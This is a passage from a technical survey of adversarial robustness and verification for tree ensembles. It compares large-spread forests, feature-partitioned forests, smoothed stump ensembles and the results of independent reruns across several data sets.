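| webspam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

On the images, adversarial accuracy rose a lot with little or no loss of clean accuracy. On webspam, the forest lost nine points of clean accuracy and gained one point of adversarial accuracy. On REWEMA, it lost nine points even at the smallest radius, 0.005. Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread forest for REWEMA relied less on a few numerical features that mattered most to the ordinary forest, and more on categorical and ordinal ones. The values of those features are widely spaced, so small shifts rarely cross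 a threshold. This explains the robustness, but the features also seem to carry less information.

Checking the large-spread forest on all the test images of 2s and 6s took 129 seconds and 0.03 GB of memory. Silva ran for 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and left 190 images undecided, with a limit of 60 seconds and 64 GB per image. With ten minutes per image, it still left 166 undecided. The two programs checked different models, so the comparison doesn't show how long Silva would need for the large-spread forest.

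Training is slower than for an ordinary forest because the time grows with the cube of the number of trees. Forests of 75 trees took at most 145 seconds to train. Training 101 trees at the largest radius took 137 seconds on the digits and about half an hour on webspam.

### Boosted trees and the knapsack problem

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara et al., 2025) extends the idea to ensembles that add up their trees' scores. The attacker must then weigh how much a change lowers the score against the size of the change.

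Under L∞ this is still easy. Attacks on different trees use different features, and one feature's change doesn't limit another's, so the attacker simply sends the input to the worst reachable leaf of every tree. The sum of the trees' separate worst cases is only a bound for ordinary boosted trees, but it is exact for large-spread ones, and a program can compute it in one pass over the nodes. (The earlier example with three stumps breaks the condition, because two of its thresholds on $x_1$ are only 0.1 apart and a radius of 0.1 requires more than 0.2.)

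Under the other norms, the problem remains NP-hard. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly $G$. Each number $s$ becomes a stump on its own feature that raises the score by $s$ if the attacker changes the feature by slightly more than $s - \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a small constant. The attacker has a budget of $G$ and has to raise the score by at least $G$. Because $\zeta$ is so small, the attacker can succeed only if some of the numbers add up to exactly $G$.

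The verifier therefore uses dynamic programming, as Wang and colleagues do for stumps, but goes through the ensemble tree by tree instead of feature by feature. Suppose the attacker can change two features, and the correct class leads by 1.15. In the first tree, changing one feature lowers the score by 0.7 and changing two lowers it by 1.1. The program records these drops, along with 0 for no changes. In the second tree, changing one feature lowers the score by 0.5. The largest total drop for two features is then $\max(1.1,\ 0.7 + 0.5) = 1.2$, which exceeds the lead, so the attack succeeds.

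For $m$ trees of depth $D$ and $k$ changed features, this takes on the order of $m\,k\,2^D$ steps. Under L1 and L2, the program multiplies the distances by a power of ten to get whole numbers. If that makes the table too large, the program can round each distance down and the budget up. With this rounding, it may flag a safe input as unsafe, but it never labels an unsafe input safe.

Training is simpler for boosted ensembles than for forests. Calzavara and colleagues changed LightGBM so that once a tree uses a threshold, later trees can't use any threshold too close to it on the same feature. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones with the thresholds that remain. This seems to work much better than moving thresholds after training. For models of the same size as in the table, clean accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.97 on the clothing images and from 0.85 to 0.97 on webspam. Adversarial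 accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.96 on webspam but fell from 0.89 to 0.88 on the clothing images.

Compared with ordinary boosted trees, the large-spread models lost no clean accuracy under L∞ and at most three percentage points under L0 and L1. It is less clear whether they are more robust. On webspam at a radius of 0.0008, Silva could only bound the ordinary model's adversarial accuracy between 0.61 and 0.97, while the large-spread model's was 0.96. The clearest gain was on the digits 2 and 6 against an attacker who can change three pixels, where adversarial accuracy rose from at most 0.65 to 0.96. On the clothing images with an L1 radius of 0.15, it fell from 0.72 to 0.66.

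The next table shows the time in seconds to check 500 test inputs. The ordinary models had the same numbers of trees and nodes as the large-spread ones. The general verifier is Silva for L∞ and the integer program for L0 and L1.

| Data set | Attack | General verifier, ordinary model | Large-spread model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts vs. dresses | L∞, 0.015 | 3,448 | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts vs. dresses | L1, 0.15 | 39 | 4 |
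| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | L∞, 0.01 | 1 | 13 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | L0, 3 pixels | 23 | 1 |
| webspam | L∞, 0.0008 | 2,142 | 4 |
| webspam | L0, 3 features | 902 | 2 |

Silva was faster on some of the digit models, and Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. On the clothing images, the speedup grew with the number of trees and exceeded 400 times for ensembles of 125 trees.

They also tested the models on the Twitter spam data with three of the properties that Chen, Liao and colleagues had enforced for every possible input. The large-spread models satisfied all three on every test input, lost at most three points of F1, and needed no more than 12 seconds per check. These checks are far faster than the repair loop that enforces the global versions, but they cover only the test inputs.

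Calzavara and colleagues compare their models only with ordinary training, because their goal is fast checking, not robustness itself. But for L∞ attacks, robust training can provide both robustness and fast checking. Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees kept high adversarial accuracy on the 2s and 6s at a radius of 0.3, twenty times the largest radius in the forest experiments, and the fast bound was almost exact. At that radius, only two trees in a large-spread ensemble could test each pixel. The case for large-spread training is stronger under L0 and L1, where the usual bound lets the attacker use the full budget separately against each tree.

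### Trees that share no features

Giving each tree its own features satisfies the large-spread condition at any radius, so an attacker who changes one feature by any amount affects at most one tree. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) builds a forest this way. The defender chooses the maximum number $b$ of features that the attacker might change. The learner splits the features at random into $2b+1$ groups of about equal size and trains one tree on each. An attacker who changes $b$ features affects at most $b$ trees, which leaves a majority of at least $b+1$ unaffected.

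Such a small forest is not very accurate, so the learner repeats the procedure with new random groups for $r$ rounds and discards rounds that do no better than a constant prediction. Each feature appears in one group per round, so an attacker who changes $k$ features can affect at most $rk$ of the $r(2b+1)$ trees.

An unaffected majority doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because some of the unaffected trees may be wrong. If $c$ trees vote correctly on the unaltered input, at least $c - rk$ still do after the attack. The prediction is certain to survive if

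$$c - rk > \frac{r(2b+1)}{2}.$$

With $b = k = 2$ and 20 rounds, there are 100 trees and the attacker can affect 40 of them, so more than 90 must be correct before the attack to guarantee a correct majority. With $b = 5$, $k = 2$ and nine rounds, there are 99 trees and the attacker can affect only 18, so 68 correct trees are enough. Training for a stronger attacker than the defender expects can therefore help, although each tree is then trained on fewer features.

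The table shows accuracy when the attacker can change zero, one or two features. Calzavara and colleagues computed it by trying every relevant change. The random subspace method trains each tree on a random 20% of the features, so different trees can share features.

| Data set | Features | Random forest | Random subspaces | Partitioned, b = 2 | Partitioned, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 30 | 0.96, 0.91, 0.80 | 0.96, 0.92, 0.87 | 0.96, 0.94, 0.87 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 |
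| spambase | 57 | 0.96, 0.58, 0.18 | 0.90, 0.82, 0.70 | 0.91, 0.83, 0.72 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.77 |
| wine | 13 | 0.98, 0.87, 0.15 | 0.97, 0.92, 0.71 | 0.98, 0.92, 0.71 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.79 |

Ordinary forests lost much of their accuracy on spambase and wine when two features could change. Random subspaces provided most of the improvement, and strict partitioning with $b = 5$ added another three to eight points of accuracy against two changes. On spambase, the partitioned forest's clean accuracy was ten points lower than the ordinary forest's. Wine has only 13 features, so with $b = 5$ each tree uses one or two of them, and a constant prediction is 73% accurate.

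For larger attacks, trying every change takes too long, so Calzavara and colleagues compute a lower bound for each input. An attacker can alter a tree's vote only by flipping a test on the input's path through the tree. For each feature, the program counts the correct trees with such a test on the path, keeping separate counts for tests flipped by raising the feature and by lowering it. It then adds up the $k$ largest counts, using only one direction per feature. If this sum plus the number of trees that are already wrong is less than half of the forest, the input is safe.

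On breast-cancer with two changed features and $b = 5$, the bound certified an accuracy of 0.892, compared with an exact adversarial accuracy of 0.90. With $b = 1$, the exact accuracy was 0.67, but the bound certified nothing because changing two features can affect up to 66 of the 99 trees.

### Smoothing an ensemble of stumps

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with its most likely prediction when random noise is added to the input. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of the noisy inputs, so it barely changes the probability of each prediction. Suppose the noise on each feature is uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and the classifier predicts the correct class with probability $p$. Shifting the input by a total of $\delta$ under L1 can lower $p$ by at most $\delta/2\lambda$. The correct class therefore keeps more than half of the probability for every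 change smaller than

$$R = 2\lambda\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the radius under L2 is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

For neural networks, nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so evaluators typically estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each input. The guarantee then holds only with high probability. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues show that stump ensembles don't need sampling. They group the stumps by feature, so each group's output depends on one feature. The noise on different features is independent, so the groups' outputs are too. A program can then add the groups one at a time, tracking the probability of every possible sum. To keep the number of sums small, it first rounds the leaf values to steps of 0.01.

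Take the input (0.5, 0.5) with uniform noise of up to 0.2 in each direction. One stump gives 0.9 if $x_1 > 0.4$ and 0.2 otherwise. The other gives 0.7 if $x_2 \le 0.6$ and 0.3 otherwise. The ensemble predicts the positive class if the average is above 0.5, so the sum has to exceed 1. After the first feature, the sum is 0.9 with probability 0.75 and 0.2 with probability 0.25. After the second, there are four possible sums:

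| Sum | Probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 | 0.5625 | positive |
| 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.1875 | positive |
| 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 | 0.1875 | negative |
| 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.0625 | negative |

The positive class has a probability of 0.75, so the certified L1 radius is $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.1$. The certificate is exact here because lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 puts half of the noisy values below the threshold.

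Horváth and colleagues also account for this noise when training the stumps. Each training point counts toward each leaf in proportion to the probability that noise sends it there. A point very close to the threshold counts about half on each side, whereas an ordinary learner puts it entirely on one. Training on clean data and adding noise only afterwards gave 26.3% clean accuracy on breast-cancer instead of 100%.

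The table compares their boosted, smoothed ensembles with the stumps that Wang and colleagues trained against L1 and L2 attacks in 2020. All figures are percentages.

| Data set | Attack | Clean, ordinary | Clean, Wang | Clean, smoothed | Under attack, Wang | Certified, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | L1, 1.0 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 64.2 | 83.9 |
| diabetes | L1, 0.05 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 72.1 |
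| Fashion-MNIST, sandals vs. sneakers | L1, 0.5 | 95.0 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 67.8 | 84.2 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | L1, 1.0 | 96.0 | 92.3 | 96.6 | 66.5 | 94.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals vs. sneakers | L2, 0.4 | 95.0 | 75.5 | 91.0 | 51.5 | 84.5 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | L2, 0.8 | 96.0 | 86.3 | 96.3 | 23.0 | 89.6 |

Smoothing did better under attack in every case, and it reduced clean accuracy only on the shoe images. Part of the gain may come from model size, since the smoothed model for the 2s and 6s has more than 500 stumps, far more than the L1 models of Wang and colleagues.

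Certifying about 2,000 images of 2s and 6s took 1.2 seconds in total. On images of 1s and 5s, computing the probabilities exactly gave an average certified radius 33% larger than sampling with 100,000 copies did, because sampling limits how close to 1 the estimate of $p$ can get.

The method also handles categorical features without assigning them an artificial order. The program computes the most an attacker could lower the score by changing each feature, and subtracts the largest of these effects from every possible sum. On a credit data set, accuracy averaged over the two classes fell from 74.1% without an attack to 52.7%, barely better than guessing, when the attacker could change one categorical feature. On a census data set, the same attack lowered it from 77.5% to 66.0%.

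The certificates hold only for the smoothed model, so the defender has to run the probability calculation for every prediction. The smoothed model's output changes gradually as a feature changes, so a person can no longer read the model as a set of thresholds. The method also can't handle ensembles of deeper trees. Horváth and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because deeper trees did worse than stumps in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the loose bound used for trees may partly explain those results.

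## How the methods compare when one team runs them all

Most of the figures so far come from researchers who invented one of the methods and also chose the radius, the depth limit and the settings of its rivals. In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues, who had no defense of their own in the comparison, trained eight kinds of tree ensemble on the same six data sets, tuned them all in the same way and checked them with one exact verifier.

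Two of the eight were ordinary, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. The other six were:

- GROOT forests
- forests that score splits by the four cases of Chen and colleagues
- TREANT forests
- forests trained on data with added uniform noise
- Andriushchenko and Hein's provably robust boosting, with stumps
- robust XGBoost, which applies the four cases to boosted trees

The data sets cover wine chemistry (178 samples in three classes), radar signals from the ionosphere (351 samples), German credit (1,000 samples), incomes from the Adult census data, malware and card fraud. The wine data set is not the larger wine-quality one used in earlier sections. Gerlach and colleagues took at most 10,000 rows from each of the Adult, malware and fraud data sets and resampled them to make the classes more balanced.

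The training radius was tuned like any other setting, so a model could be trained at one radius and tested at another. The tuning program searched for settings that gave both high clean accuracy and high adversarial accuracy. Each method had a total of 48 hours per data set for training, tuning and verification. TREANT and the noisy forests produced no results on the three large data sets, mostly because TREANT ran out of time.

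Gerlach and colleagues repeated the training experiment seven times but kept the same test set. The repetitions therefore don't average out the effect of which inputs happened to be in it. The wine test set has about 36 inputs, so a single input can change a score by almost three percentage points.

### A radius derived from an ordinary forest

The test radius is the size of change at which an attacker can flip about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions. The search for it works as follows:

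1. Tune and train an ordinary random forest.
2. Guess a radius, and let a solver look for a successful attack of at most that size on each test input.
3. Compute the share of correct predictions that the attacks flip.
4. Adjust the guess with Newton's method, or by interpolating between the two best guesses so far, and return to step 2. Stop when the share is close to 10% or when the last two guesses differ by only about $10^{-6}$.

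The program stores the smallest successful attack on each input, so later rounds recheck only the inputs that are still in doubt. Solving the integer programs takes most of the time, and this time grew very steeply with the depth and number of trees. However, the number of trees had little effect on the radius. A forest with a tenth of the trees gave a similar radius, and did so 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

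Gerlach and colleagues aimed for only 10% because they expected detection software to flag larger changes. The table shows the radii, and its last column gives the share of correct predictions that the ordinary forest actually lost in the later comparison, calculated from its median accuracies.

| Data set | Radius | Correct predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 | 4% |
| Wine chemistry | 0.05 | 11% |
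| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 10% |
| Malware | 0.007 | 29% |
| Adult | 0.0033 | 1% |
| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 87% |

The target was met on only two of the six data sets. The later comparison used different forests from the radius search, because the tuning now also rewarded adversarial accuracy. This could explain why the forests for German credit and Adult lost less than 10%, but it can't explain the results for malware or card fraud.

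Gerlach and colleagues don't explain the 87%. One possible cause is a feature with whole-number values. If a feature runs from 0 to 3,300 in steps of 1, scaling it to the range from 0 to 1 puts neighbouring values 0.0003 apart. An ordinary forest places its thresholds halfway between them, 0.00015 from the nearest value. No attack on this feature works at a smaller radius, but at 0.00015 every input next to a threshold becomes vulnerable at once, so the share of flipped predictions jumps and the search stops there. Consistent with this guess, the radius for card fraud varied by only 2% across ten repetitions, compared with 20% to 70% on the other data sets. If the guess is right, many of the successful attacks on card fraud use values that no real transaction has.

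The procedure also uses the smallest attack radius on the data sets where an ordinary forest is most fragile. The radius for German credit is about 400 times the one for card fraud, so comparing adversarial accuracies on the two doesn't show which problem is harder. The radius depends on the forest's weaknesses, not on what an attacker can do. In the Adult census data, working hours run from 1 to 99 a week, so if the features are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0033 is about 20 minutes. Calzavara and colleagues assumed that attackers could add up to eight hours in the same data.

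### Card fraud and the other five data sets

The methods differ most on card fraud. Training time is for the final model only and leaves out the tuning.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s |
| Four-case forest | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 s |
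| Provable boosting | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 s |
| Robust XGBoost | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 s |

GROOT kept almost all of its accuracy under attack after a few seconds of training. Provable boosting did slightly better but took 47 minutes to train. Robust XGBoost lost almost half of its correct predictions under attack. It still did better than ordinary boosted trees, which scored 0.03, so Gerlach and colleagues are too harsh on it for this data set when they write that they are unsure why it brought no improvement in robustness.

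The next table gives clean and adversarial accuracy on the other data sets.

| Method | Wine chemistry | Malware | Ionosphere | German credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.97, 0.86 | 0.58, 0.41 | 0.92, 0.83 | 0.73, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.84 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.93, 0.84 | 0.56, 0.45 | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.69, 0.66 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| GROOT forest | 0.97, 0.86 | 0.59, 0.58 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.85, 0.84 |
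| Four-case forest | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.60, 0.57 | 0.94, 0.88 | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| Noisy forest | 0.98, 0.84 | – | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.78, 0.50 | – |
| TREANT forest | 0.91, 0.77 | – | 0.91, 0.88 | 0.69, 0.66 | – |
| Provable boosting | 0.94, 0.83 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.73, 0.72 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| Robust XGBoost | 0.95, 0.87 | 0.59, 0.46 | 0.91, 0.80 | 0.73, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.85 |

Adversarial accuracy averaged over all six data sets was 0.78 for both GROOT forests and provable boosting and 0.77 for four-case forests, differences too small to rank the three. Robust XGBoost averaged 0.68, ordinary forests 0.62 and ordinary boosted trees 0.60.

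Every defended method came within a few points of the ordinary forest's clean accuracy, except TREANT on wine. The forest with random noise did as well as TREANT on ionosphere, but on German credit it had the highest clean accuracy of all and by far the lowest adversarial accuracy.

### Why ordinary models sometimes kept up

On wine, German credit and Adult, an ordinary forest was about as robust as the defended ones. This is partly a result of the experiment's design. If an attacker can flip only 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, even a perfect defense can recover only that 10%. GROOT recovered all the predictions it could on ionosphere, but Adult had almost none to recover.

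Tuning also helped because some ordinary forests are harder to evade than others with similar clean accuracy, and the tuning program could pick those. A defender with an exact verifier can therefore get some robustness without a special learner, at least at small radii.

Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can look robust because it mostly predicts the more common class. They suspect the ordinary boosted trees of this on card fraud, and say these trees give up clean accuracy for robustness. But in their results table, these trees have almost the same clean accuracy as the forest and the lowest adversarial accuracy of all.

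The suspicion fits other results better. In the German credit data, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so a constant prediction is right about 70% of the time under any attack. The best method reached 0.72, or about four more correct predictions out of 200. On card fraud, provable boosting has the same accuracy with and without an attack, as a constant prediction would. The paper gives neither the class shares after resampling nor the share of fraud that each model caught, so a reader can't rule out a constant prediction. Ionosphere is the clearest evidence of a real gain, because the more common class makes up only 64% of the data and GROOT reached 0.92 under attack.

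### The cost of verification

Gerlach and colleagues checked every model with Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program, using the open-source solver SCIP. Verifying a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. On any one data set, the slowest model took about 100 times as long to verify as the fastest.

Boosted models were generally faster to verify than forests. Ordinary boosted trees and robust XGBoost were fastest, and provable boosting took somewhat longer, about as long as TREANT forests. Ordinary, GROOT and four-case forests took roughly ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees. Tuning chose a different depth and number of trees for each method, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from how each method places its thresholds. The general solver was unnecessary for provable boosting, because Andriushchenko and Hein's exact calculation for stumps needs no integer program.

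Verification time matters most during tuning, because the defender has to verify every candidate model to compare adversarial accuracies. GROOT and four-case forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, whereas provable boosting took about ten times as long to train as to verify. If these ratios hold on card fraud, training and verifying each candidate would take 28 to 250 seconds for a GROOT forest and about 3,100 seconds for provable boosting. In 48 hours, a defender could try 680 to 6,300 settings for GROOT and about 55 for provable boosting. GROOT trains more than 1,000 times as fast as provable boosting, but with verification included it would be only 12 to 110 times as fast.

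To save time, Gerlach and colleagues verified only a small part of the validation data during tuning. To save more, they suggest using approximate verification for the candidates, although their first trials with a heuristic verifier gave inconsistent results. They also suggest testing each candidate on a few inputs and dropping the weak ones early.

### How the original claims held up

GROOT's speed advantage held up in the 2025 rerun. Vos and Verwer had reported that GROOT forests train 100 to 1,000 times faster than provable boosting, and the rerun found a factor between 27 and 1,100, depending on the data set. TREANT forests took 1,300 to 5,500 times as long to train as GROOT forests on the three data sets where they finished. GROOT forests took 2 to 14 times as long as ordinary forests, but never more than about three seconds.

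The robustness results are harder to compare. The other large rerun, by Guo and colleagues in 2022, also tested their own method, PRAdaBoost. Its ensemble comparison covers 18 data sets, with up to 100 trees per ensemble. Provable boosting ran out of time on three image data sets, so the second column averages over the other 15, where every method finished.

| Ensemble | Adversarial accuracy, 18 data sets | Adversarial accuracy, 15 data sets |
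|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AdaBoost | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary forest | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Robust XGBoost | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Four-case forest | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GROOT forest | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Provable boosting | – | 0.80 |
| PRAdaBoost | 0.79 | 0.81 |

In both reruns, GROOT forests score within about a point of provable boosting, and robust XGBoost is well behind. The reruns differ on how fragile ordinary forests are, mainly because they use different attack radii. On ionosphere, the ordinary forest scored 0.11 when Guo and colleagues let the attacker move each feature by a tenth of its range, and 0.83 when Gerlach and colleagues used a radius of 0.04.

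The radius also seems to determine whether GROOT's exact formula is worth using. GROOT forests beat four-case forests by eight points in Guo and colleagues' tests but by less than one point in Gerlach and colleagues' tests. At a tiny radius, few training points lie close enough to a threshold to cross it, so the four cases rarely miss anything that matters.

For single trees, Vos and Verwer found a gap of only about two points in 2020, possibly because of how they prepared the data. On a banknote data set with a radius of 0.1, they reported an adversarial accuracy of 0.930 for an ordinary tree and 0.943 for GROOT. When they tested the same data for their paper on optimal trees, with a radius of 0.09, the figures were 0.589 and 0.684. Such a large drop makes sense only if the two experiments scaled the features differently. The 2020 experiment probably measured the 0.1 in each feature's original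 units, which for banknotes is a much weaker attack than a tenth of the feature's range.

Tree depth also affects the comparison. The 2020 trees had at most four levels, while Guo and colleagues set no depth limit for GROOT and the four-case method. They found that both methods' training error under attack sometimes rose as a tree added leaves. A shallow tree can add few leaves, so its error has little room to rise this way.

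In both reruns, Robust XGBoost did worse than Chen and colleagues' claim of "consistent and substantial improvements" had suggested. The disagreement is mostly about tabular data. On images, Guo and colleagues confirm much of the claim, with Robust XGBoost reaching an adversarial accuracy of 0.84 on the 2s and 6s and 0.96 on one pair of clothing classes. On the wine-quality data it reached 0.11, while a constant prediction reaches 0.63. Chen and colleagues' own gains on tabular data were also small, and they measured mean distortion, which can rise slightly while adversarial accuracy at a given radius stays low.

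TREANT's strongest results were against attackers who had a limited budget and could change only a few chosen features. The reruns instead tested it against attackers who could change every feature within a box. Vos and Verwer could express this box exactly in TREANT's rules only after they changed the code to let the attacker use each rule once per feature. In their first tests, without this change, TREANT did poorly. Guo and colleagues made the same change. The reruns therefore show that TREANT is slow and has no advantage against the box, but they don't contradict the original results.

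Robust training can also make a model less robust. On har1v2, a 561-feature data set used by Guo and colleagues, the ordinary forest reached 0.83 under attack, GROOT 0.79 and the four-case forest 0.50. Some of their baseline figures need caution, because they report exactly the same mean and standard deviation for the ordinary single tree on the diabetes and banknote data, which suggests a copying error.

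### Other comparisons that include trees

Few independent studies include trees with robust splits. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) is an exception, although it is about detecting attacks on a finished model. In its experiments, XGBoost was generally the most accurate, while successful attacks on random forests and GROOT ensembles tended to have a larger median distortion. These attacks also tended to lie farther from the normal data, so ordinary outlier detectors caught them more easily.

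Other results also suggest that undefended forests are harder to evade than undefended boosted trees. Gerlach and colleagues found this on five of six data sets, all except malware. In Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing tests, an ordinary forest resisted a black-box attack slightly better than an XGBoost model retrained on altered copies. A defender who needs some robustness but can't modify the training algorithm may therefore do better to start with a forest. Boosted trees usually have higher clean accuracy, although not in Gerlach and colleagues' study, where the models were also tuned for robustness.

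Forests are still easy to evade in absolute terms. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest was the most accurate of three intrusion detectors on unaltered traffic, at 99.98%, but its accuracy fell to 27% at a radius of 0.01, while a convolutional neural network kept 96%. The attack follows gradients, which a forest doesn't have, so the altered records presumably came from a neural network. A direct search against the forest could lower its accuracy further. Even on unaltered traffic, the forest never correctly detected ARP spoofing, a rare attack type.

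Most security studies that defend their trees only add altered copies of records to the training data. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) compared random forests, XGBoost, LightGBM and isolation forests on two data sets of traffic from connected devices, using attacks that respect the constraints of real traffic. All the ordinarily trained models lost a lot of accuracy. After retraining, isolation forests held up best on one task and random forests on another. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) uses a similar design with three data sets and four kinds of tree ensemble, each trained with and without altered records.

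Benchmarks for tabular data mostly concern neural networks. *TabularBench* (Simonetto and Ghamizi, 2024) evaluated more than 200 models with seven defenses across finance, healthcare and security, but it covers only deep learning. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) includes ordinary XGBoost alongside deep models and large models pretrained on many tables. Most of them resisted evasion poorly, and the pretrained models were generally more vulnerable than the best of the others. Neither benchmark tests GROOT, provable boosting or any other robust tree learner, so nobody has yet compared defended trees with defended neural networks under the benchmarks' realistic attacks.
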